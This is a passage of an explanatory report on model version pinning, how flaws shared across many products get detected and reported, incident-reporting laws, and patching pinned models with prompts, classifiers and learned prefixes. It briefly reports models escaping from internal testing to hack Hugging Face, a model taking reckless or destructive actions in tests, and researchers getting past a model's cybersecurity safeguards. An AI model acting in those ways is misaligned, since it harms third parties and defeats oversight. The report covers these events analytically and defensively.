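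If it did, the Sunday fix would not have helped those customers, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and companies that use the API write their own. They would have had to wait for the rollback.

Products pinned to a dated snapshot did not receive the April update. The newest dated version of GPT-4o, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, is five months older than the update. It may have had some sycophantic tendency of its own, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but the update cannot have caused it.

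Those customers also missed the March 2025 improvements. OpenAI had planned to include them in a dated model within weeks, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that OpenAI had still not released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. A company that wanted the March version in its product therefore had to use the alias and accept whichever version OpenAI pointed it to next. OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026.

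### The case against automatic updates

A well-known example of the risk of automatic updates comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

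Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on the main program. This did not protect them, because the setting did not apply to configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. Customers who pin a model are in a similar position, because the provider can still change the software that runs the model even if the weights stay the same.

A bad model update is easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's faulty file was, because the model runs on the provider's machines. Once the provider restores the old version, the flaw is gone from the next call. But a flaw can still spread quickly if everyone receives the update at once, as happened with CrowdStrike's file in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

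### How often developers leave models unpinned

In two studies, a research group treated calls to an unpinned model as a "code smell", a coding habit that makes a program harder to maintain or less reliable without necessarily being a bug. For both studies, the group searched open-source Python projects with a program that reads source code without running it.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found unpinned calls in 72 of 200 projects (36%). Of the five habits studied, this one produced the most alerts, 2,472 out of 6,337, but appeared in fewer projects than most of the others. The researchers explain that once a project adopts an alias, its developers repeat it throughout the code. A manual check of 23 alerts confirmed 22, but the study did not measure how many unpinned calls the detection program missed.

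The larger follow-up, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found at least one unpinned call in 381 of 692 projects, or 55%. Unpinned calls made up 15,100 of the 28,617 alerts, more than the other eight habits in the study combined.

This time the researchers also compared the program's results with those of human annotators. In the sample, the program found 97 cases of unpinned calls and the annotators found 98, with 84 in common. The program examined each file separately, so it could make mistakes when a project set the model's name in another file.

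The increase from 36% to 55% does not show that pinning became less common. Both studies drew 100 projects from the same earlier collection but chose the others by different rules. The second study also accepted less popular projects and used an extended version of the program.

The 55% is the share of projects that contain at least one unpinned call, not the share of all calls to AI models that are unpinned. A small public project may make very few calls. The figure is also weak evidence about commercial software, where most of the traffic probably is. Undated snapshot names such as `gpt-6-astra` make such counts harder.

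Both studies advise developers to pin model versions, mainly because the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice. The same code may then start to give different answers. Because the project's own history doesn't record the change, a developer looking for the cause of a new fault cannot tell which model produced an earlier answer. With a pinned version, the developer can repeat an old test and compare the results, provided the pinned version stays the same.

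Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending every call through one central piece of code that accepts only pinned names, with automated checks that reject aliases before a change goes live. They also advise developers to record the model's identifier with each run and to update it through change control, where each change is planned and someone reviews and tests it.

Following that last piece of advice limits the damage from an old flaw. In the formula, pinning alone leaves S high after a fix, and only regular updates lower it. The detector checks whether a project has pinned its model but not whether anyone updates the pin, so a project that pinned its model in 2024 and never looked at it again passes.

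## Whether many separate products find a shared flaw sooner or later

A flaw in a model with thousands of customers can go unnoticed because each customer sees so little of it, even though many people could catch it.

The optimistic view is that many products find a shared flaw sooner because their customers send the model inputs its developer would never think to test, such as a supplier's odd invoice layout or code in a language that few people still use. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially in uses they did not foresee. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, make a similar case for collecting reports from the public, which they believe reveal problems that other evaluations miss. Customers also often learn the right answer. An accounts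 department finds out about a misread total when the supplier complains, while the developer sees only a plausible number. One customer's discovery can then lead to a fix for everyone who uses the model. Complaints about GPT-4o's sycophancy spread within two days of its release.

The pessimistic view is that most customers have no reason to suspect the model. Language models make occasional mistakes, and a company that changed its own prompt last week will look there first. If rewording the prompt fixes the problem, the company has little reason to tell anyone, and other customers still have the flaw. Odd references to goblins kept appearing in OpenAI models' answers for months.

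### 1,400 cases and 14 reports

Suppose a model has 1,000 customers who each make 2,000 calls a day, and a flaw spoils 1 call in 10,000. That makes 200 cases a day, or 1,400 a week, but the average customer gets only 1.4 a week. If the cases occur at random, the number a customer gets in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting exactly k is e^(−1.4) × 1.4^k / k!.

| Cases in one week | Customers |
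|---|---|
| None | 247 |
| 1 | 345 |
| 2 | 242 |
| 3 | 113 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 5 or more | 14 |

More than half of the customers see one case or none. A customer that becomes suspicious only after five cases will wait 25 days on average, even if it notices every one.

Suppose customers report 1% of cases to the provider, which is only a guess. The provider would receive 14 reports a week, and the fifth would arrive after two and a half days on average. By pooling reports, the provider could therefore find the flaw ten times as fast as one attentive customer could.

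Reports from many products reveal a shared flaw sooner only if the provider can tell that they belong together. If the provider also receives about 1,000 unrelated complaints a week, chance alone typically moves the total by about 32 in either direction, so 14 extra complaints about tables will not stand out. But if it sorts complaints by type and normally gets ten a week about tables, a week with 24 is conspicuous, because chance would produce a count that high only about once in 8,000 weeks.

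Flaws that do a little harm in every product are the hardest to find, but real flaws are rarely spread so evenly. If only ten of the customers send the kind of table that triggers this flaw, each gets 20 bad answers a day and will probably notice within a week.

### Three bugs in August 2025

The serving bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 affected customers very unevenly. Anthropic published the share of Sonnet 4 requests that the misrouting bug sent to the wrong servers on each platform:

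| Platform | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | The other two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Affected |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | Not affected |
| Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Not affected |

At these rates, a customer making 2,000 calls a day would have had 16 misrouted requests a day on Anthropic's services in early August, three or four a day on Bedrock at the peak, and fewer than one every four months on Vertex AI. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some probably had several in a row while their colleagues had none.

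The other two bugs appeared about three weeks after the misrouting began. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The other, the compiler bug, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

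Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and opened a formal incident about a week later. The first entry in Anthropic's public log is dated 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began and five days after the company corrected the routing on its own services.

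Anthropic's evaluations had not picked up the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Privacy rules also slowed the search by restricting engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company also lacked a good way to match complaints to its own recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine load-balancing change sharply increased the misrouting, but nobody immediately connected the two.

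The bug that produced foreign characters lasted eight days, and the misrouting lasted 30. One likely reason is that a Thai word in an English sentence is obviously a malfunction, while a slightly worse answer could have many causes.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought this plan relied too much on evaluations. He pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results.

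### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, Anthropic again struggled to explain complaints about worse answers. This time the causes were the three changes to Claude Code and related products.

| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |
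| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, before two of the three changes had been made, so the problem kept changing during the investigation. Each change affected different users at different times, and at first neither staff using the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the reported problems. Anthropic could immediately rule out the API, which narrowed the search to the product layer.

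Anthropic's tests had shown that reduced reasoning gave slightly weaker results and much shorter delays, so this was not really a failure of detection. The company judged the trade-off worthwhile and told users about it in the product, but reversed the decision after enough of them complained.

The clearing bug was much harder to find. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use all missed it. It appeared only after a session had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The bug probably also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the product could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Users reported this as a separate problem.

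A similar fault at a gateway had no visible effect on the answers. In July 2026 LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, found that some long Claude Code sessions on Bedrock were losing their stored text. The loss showed only in the number of tokens read from storage, which none of LiteLLM's tests or monitoring measured.

In its account of the spring problems, Anthropic credits users with finding them, by sending examples through the product's feedback command or posting reproducible cases online. Engineers could read these conversations because the users had chosen to share them, and the account does not list privacy among the obstacles.

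One user, Stella Laurenzo, had enough data to study the decline alone. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms closely match the three causes, although Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in her audit. Few customers keep records on that scale. Other users lost some trust in the company, and some said they felt "gaslit" by its first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

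These two episodes are the best evidence that pooled user reports can expose a flaw that a provider's own tests miss. But the conditions were favourable, because many Claude Code users are programmers who watch the model work, know what good output looks like and complain in public. InfoQ quotes a commenter who observed that in an automated pipeline a drop in quality can stay invisible until three tasks later. Postmortems also cover only flaws that somebody found. Customers can sometimes detect changes without waiting for complaints, by sending a model the same questions at intervals and testing statistically whether the answers have changed.

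### Sending one report to several providers

A user who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accept anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organisations. One system's form has 53 fields and another's has seven. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

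Most of the forms also fail to collect what an engineer would need. Developers told the researchers that they want to know the model's version and how the user reached it, such as through a website, the API or another company's product. That route was the deciding factor in the misrouting of 2025. Most forms have a field for the model's name, but they leave the version and route to free text or omit them.

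Most developers' reporting forms are poorly suited to a flaw in reading tables. Of the four company channels in the survey, three accept security vulnerabilities and the fourth accepts safety incidents. Users report ordinary wrong answers through customer support or a feedback button, where no other provider will see them.

Proposals for better disclosure borrow from software security, where a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) suggested extending this practice to any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. They also proposed a shared list of flaws modelled on CVE, the public catalogue that numbers each known software vulnerability, so that two companies could tell when they were looking at the same flaw. *Red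 Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes disclosure centres that would forward reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3".

Longpre and colleagues built a working version, FLARE-AI. A user answers three yes-or-no questions, which determine the rest of the form, and then fills in as few as six required fields. The program turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read. It suggests recipients based on the model named, and the user decides which developers, databases and security agencies receive a copy.

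By default, FLARE-AI does not store the reports. This protects the people who file them and avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal. It also means the system does not count how many people have reported the same problem, so the recipients must still sort 14 scattered reports to learn what they show together.

The researchers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws, which helped them remove confusing terms and add missing options. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They leave coverage of flaws that spread through fine-tuning and API dependencies to future work.

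### What incident databases can catch

An incident database collects cases in which a system caused harm or nearly did. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits the databases of the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA with helping to improve aviation safety, partly because they include near misses as well as accidents. The AI Incident Database applies the idea to AI, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that it and similar collections contain only what people have published or volunteered. Developers usually keep the detailed records to themselves.

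*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within its scope. If half the cases that reached each filter passed it, only 1.6% would pass all six. Sudden, dramatic cases clearly caused by AI, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online, are the most likely to pass. A misread figure in an invoice is less likely to reach the database because it has none of these features.

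Such databases are therefore better suited to preventing known failures from recurring than to discovering hard-to-notice ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses its records of agents' failures as starting points for new tests, and makes no claims about how common the failures are. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not by itself lead to learning or lower risk, and says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

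### Legal duties to report incidents

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists these incidents as harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems describes anything close to such an incident.

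Much more dramatic events have also fallen outside the law. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered the law, and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. OpenAI then asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation, but only for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so the law would still not cover ordinary wrong answers.

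Downstream customers would learn little from the reports in any case. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and California will publish only an annual summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that reports under that law will also be exempt. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

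The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A flaw in a hiring tool could conceivably qualify if it led to discrimination. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Most of the separate rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027.

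The European reporting duty has at least started to produce reports and questions. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No public case yet shows that a reporting duty has revealed an ordinary model flaw, but California's reports are confidential, so a success there might never become known.

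## Patching a pinned model without changing its weights

A developer who finds a flaw in a model's weights can often suppress it before pinned customers migrate, or even before a corrected version exists. The developer can change the model's instructions, block some requests and answers, or send some requests to another model. Some of these patches take only hours to deploy, but most also spoil some good answers.

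### One pinned name, changing safeguards

The promise that a pinned model will stay the same does not cover the serving stack. Anthropic warns that updates to the stack occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour, but in the summer of 2026 the differences were larger.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners can use. Fable 5 has extra safeguards in its serving stack, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Over the next two months Anthropic changed those safeguards three times under the same name, `claude-fable-5`:

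- By 11 June it had replaced a hidden safeguard against helping people build rival AI models with a visible one.
- On 1 July the model returned from a suspension with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.
- On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch.

A health app pinned to Fable 5 could have received a refusal on 6 August and a full answer to the same question a few days later. Pinning fixed the weights the app called, but Anthropic could still change which questions it let the model answer. Such changes are a problem for customers who need stable results, but they also let pinned customers receive fixes without changing their own software.

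Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original plan for a hidden safeguard that would make the model less useful for building rival models. Its methods included rewriting prompts, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small add-on. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An add-on leaves the original weights unchanged, but the customer in effect gets answers from a different model.

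Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers protested. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's apology, which describes a real trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so Anthropic has to make it broader, which blocks more harmless requests.

### Instructions, tools and sampling code

| Patch | Who can apply it | How quickly | Does it reach API customers who write their own instructions? | Main cost |
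|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Hours | No | Can weaken other answers |
| Limits on tools | Whoever runs the tools | As soon as the code changes | Only for tools the provider runs | Legitimate actions fail or wait for approval |
| Sampling code | The model's host | One software release | Yes | Also affects text that needs the banned tokens |
| Safety classifier | The host, or a customer with its own filter | Days to weeks if it needs training | Yes, if the host runs it | Blocks harmless requests |
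| Routing to another model | The host or the customer | Quickly, if the other model is already running | Yes, though Anthropic makes its fallback optional | A different, often weaker model answers |
| Learned prefix | Whoever runs the weights | Hours of training, plus testing | Yes, if the host adds it | Can make answers repetitive or less accurate |

Changing the system prompt is the quickest patch because it only requires editing text. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that some of their answers on child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and left the fixes in training for later models.

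This patch, like OpenAI's emergency prompt change against sycophancy, does not reach companies that use the API. A company with a counselling app has to learn about the weakness and write an instruction itself. Instructions can also have side effects. Anthropic found that one line asking Claude Code for shorter answers lowered a test score by 3%.

Limits on an agent's tools can prevent harmful actions even when the model still chooses them. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. A company whose agent does this can remove its delete command, let it work only on a copy of the data, or require a person's approval. The company's own software usually carries out the agent's actions, so the company can add these limits without waiting for the provider. The limits can also stop the agent from deleting files it should delete or make it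 wait for approval, and they don't correct errors in what the model writes, such as a wrong figure in a report.

Changing the sampling code is a less precise fix. A host could set the probability of every Thai character to zero whenever a user writes in English. This would stop stray Thai words for all customers, whatever their prompts, but it would also prevent English speakers from getting Thai translations. Sampling code works on tokens, so it can be used to block specific words but not bad arguments.

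### What safety classifiers catch and what they cost

A safety classifier checks a request, an answer or both, and blocks those that resemble the content it was trained to recognise. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. To change what the classifier catches, the company rewrites the rules and retrains the classifier. A customer's prompt does not switch the classifier off. AWS documents the same kind of refusal for customers who use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock.

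*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports the most detailed recent results for a production system. It describes a two-stage system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first stage, a probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The researchers trained it on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

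If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second model scores the exchange too. Anthropic made this model by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for the task. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second model's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs:

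| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

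Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The original 2025 system added 23.7% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final design. At the previous design's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the last improvement could easily be luck. All four designs dealt only with weapons, so the results don't show how well a classifier would catch other flaws.

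A refusal rate of 0.05%, which includes some requests that deserved refusal, matters a great deal when the flaw is also rare. In the earlier example, customers made 10 million calls a day and got 1,000 flawed outputs. A classifier that wrongly blocked 0.05% of calls would stop about 5,000 good answers a day. Even if it caught every flawed output, customers would lose five good answers for each bad one. That trade-off is reasonable for blocking weapons instructions, but probably not for catching misread invoices.

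Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Eighteen days later Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

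The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging among the uses its classifiers are not meant to block, but it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably safe so that it is more likely to catch dangerous ones. It calls this a "safety margin", and Fable 5 had a larger one than any earlier model.

Narrowing a classifier also takes time. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules, consulting experts and retraining. In its tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to another model. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at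 launch, but that its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

Google has tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that checking every exchange with an equally capable model could double the cost, while a probe costs far less. But probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones, so a patch that works well on support tickets may miss the same problem in a 200-page contract.

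Customers can also run their own filter in front of any provider's model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of open models for this purpose. The smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, can check every request with little delay, and a larger one with 4 billion can review borderline cases.

### When another model answers instead

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead. API customers have to ask for this fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request otherwise comes back as a successful response, with the reason in a separate field and often no answer. If the ticket sorter described earlier checked only for errors, it would record a success but have no category for the ticket.

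A customer can name up to three fallback models or choose "default". With "default", Anthropic picks the model according to the type of refusal and can change its choice without telling the customer, so the setting is in effect an alias inside a pinned call. After one refusal, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The response always names the model that answered, so a customer who records that field can at least tell which answers came from a fallback model.

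A classifier that stops people from extracting the model's private reasoning can also trigger refusals for a product whose output format includes a field called "reasoning". "Default" has no substitute model for these requests, so the customer has to rewrite its prompt. Anthropic charges for these refusals even if the model wrote nothing, on the grounds that false alarms in this category are rare.

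### A learned prefix

A model converts the words of an instruction into lists of numbers before processing them. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch made by training such numbers directly while the model's own weights stay frozen. The patch is a prefix of 50 artificial tokens added to the start of every request. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, the prefix has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

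To train the prefix, the researchers needed a second model that already behaved better. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they collected the better model's answers and adjusted the prefix P until the flawed model was likely to give the same ones. For a request x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the flawed model gives to the next token. The loss is small when the prefix makes each token of the better answer likely.

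The second stage, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same request, a safe one from the better model and an unsafe one from the flawed model. Let r(y) be the probability of answer y with the prefix divided by its probability without it. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log r(safe) − log r(unsafe)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the prefix raises the chance of the safe answer more than that of the unsafe one. Both stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, the patched model preferred safe answers no more often than chance. The second stage alone reduced toxic language but made the text much less fluent.

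The researchers compared the prefix with a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", and with the better model itself:

| Test | Model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
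| Answers with gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 70% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The starting rates are high because the toxicity prompts came from a set that tends to provoke toxic text and the researchers had trained the refusal-test models to be too compliant. In another test with three known methods of bypassing refusals, the prefix blocked every attempt and the written instruction blocked none.

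The prefix is also small and quick to train. On Llama-2-7B, training took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with roughly 96 hours for the better model. The patch is a 4.7-megabyte file, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model, and it increased the computing needed for each answer by 2.5%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable parts inside the model, reduced toxicity slightly more (73% against 69%) but increased computing per answer by 24%.

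A developer can patch a model with examples from a safer version of a different model. When the researchers patched Llama-2 with examples from a safer Llama-3, 5% of prompts produced a toxic answer, compared with 18.3% when the examples came from a safer Llama-2.

The effect on quality is harder to judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the patch against toxicity lowered the two Llama models' scores by less than one percentage point, but it lowered Aya-23's from 49.4% to 44.0%. Arif and colleagues did not test whether the patch against harmful requests made models refuse harmless ones, which is the main risk of such a patch.

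Some of the published examples are not encouraging. Patched Vicuna-7B had to continue one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting. Both times it wrote that the friend was "very social and outgoing", followed by almost the same text. It avoided "he" and "she" by ignoring what the prompts said about each friend.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In another of the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B, a prefix against toxicity left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer, rather than 12.5%. The same program chose the training pairs and scored the toxicity tests, so the prefix may have been partly fitted to that program's scoring.

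Patches also interfered with each other. With the toxic share at 43%, the researchers tried to add protection against gender bias. Training the same prefix further raised the toxic share to 58%, even with old examples mixed in. Putting a second prefix after the first raised it to 83%, and averaging two separately trained prefixes returned it to 100%, the level without a patch. When they added a third patch, against harmful requests, the toxic share reached 85% or more however they combined the patches. The paper's conclusion that patches combine by "simple concatenation" does not fit these results. A provider that fixed flaws one after another in this way could bring the first one back.

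API customers can't install such a prefix, because a text API does not accept raw numbers in place of words. But a provider could add it for all customers, including those who write their own instructions. The experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models most API customers use.

### Whether it is enough to hide a flaw

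The main objection to all these patches is that the flaw remains and can return, and the prefix experiments offer some evidence of this. Arif and colleagues also measured how unequally a model divided its probability between female and male words, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a completely one-sided one. In Vicuna-13B, the patch removed every gendered word from the answers but only reduced this imbalance from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 in the better model. The patch reduced the imbalance more in the two smaller models, from 0.67 to 0.47 and from 0.64 to 0.26.

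A hidden flaw can also surprise the people who maintain the patch, as happened when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround for the compiler bug.

However, a flaw that never reaches an answer does not harm users. In the earlier example, pinned customers received about 86,600 flawed outputs after the fix. A patch that suppressed 90% of them from the first day would reduce that to about 8,700, less than half the number that remained even with much faster migration. The patch would also protect customers who ignore every notice until the shutdown date.

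Filtering works for narrow flaws that a program can recognise from the text. Stray Thai characters and references to goblins are easy to spot, and a filter can check suggested software libraries against a list of versions with known security holes. Cybersecurity is harder because an attacker and a company's own security team may send the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authority. The text often doesn't reveal this, so Fable 5's classifiers also block many legitimate users.

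Patches work much less well for errors of judgement. A misread total on an invoice looks like any other number, and a filter could catch it only by reading the invoice correctly. A second model might make the same mistake, since models often share errors. Filters also can't search for overconfidence, flattery or a habit of editing code before understanding it, because these have no fixed wording or subject. An instruction can push a model away from such habits, but it can't supply the right judgement in each case. OpenAI began replacing the sycophantic GPT-4o a day after changing its prompt, and Anthropic is trying to correct the self-harm problem when training later models. Customers pinned to a model with such a flaw still have to migrate to get rid of it.

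## Checking whether a pinned model has changed

Providers can patch a pinned model without telling customers. A customer whose results suddenly shift has to work out whether the model or their own software changed. Sending an old question again and comparing the answers isn't enough to tell, because an unchanged model can also answer the same question differently.

### Why identical requests get different answers

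Some of the variation comes from random sampling, which customers can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the sampling code always takes the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

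The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4, but it would calculate 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. A server handles several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The probabilities behind an answer therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines wrote code that always adds in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the new code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

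A useful test has to distinguish a lasting change from this noise. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did so by comparing features such as vocabulary and emotional tone, but they had each OpenAI model write 2,000 fictional reviews, which is a lot of text for a routine check.

### Log-probability tracking

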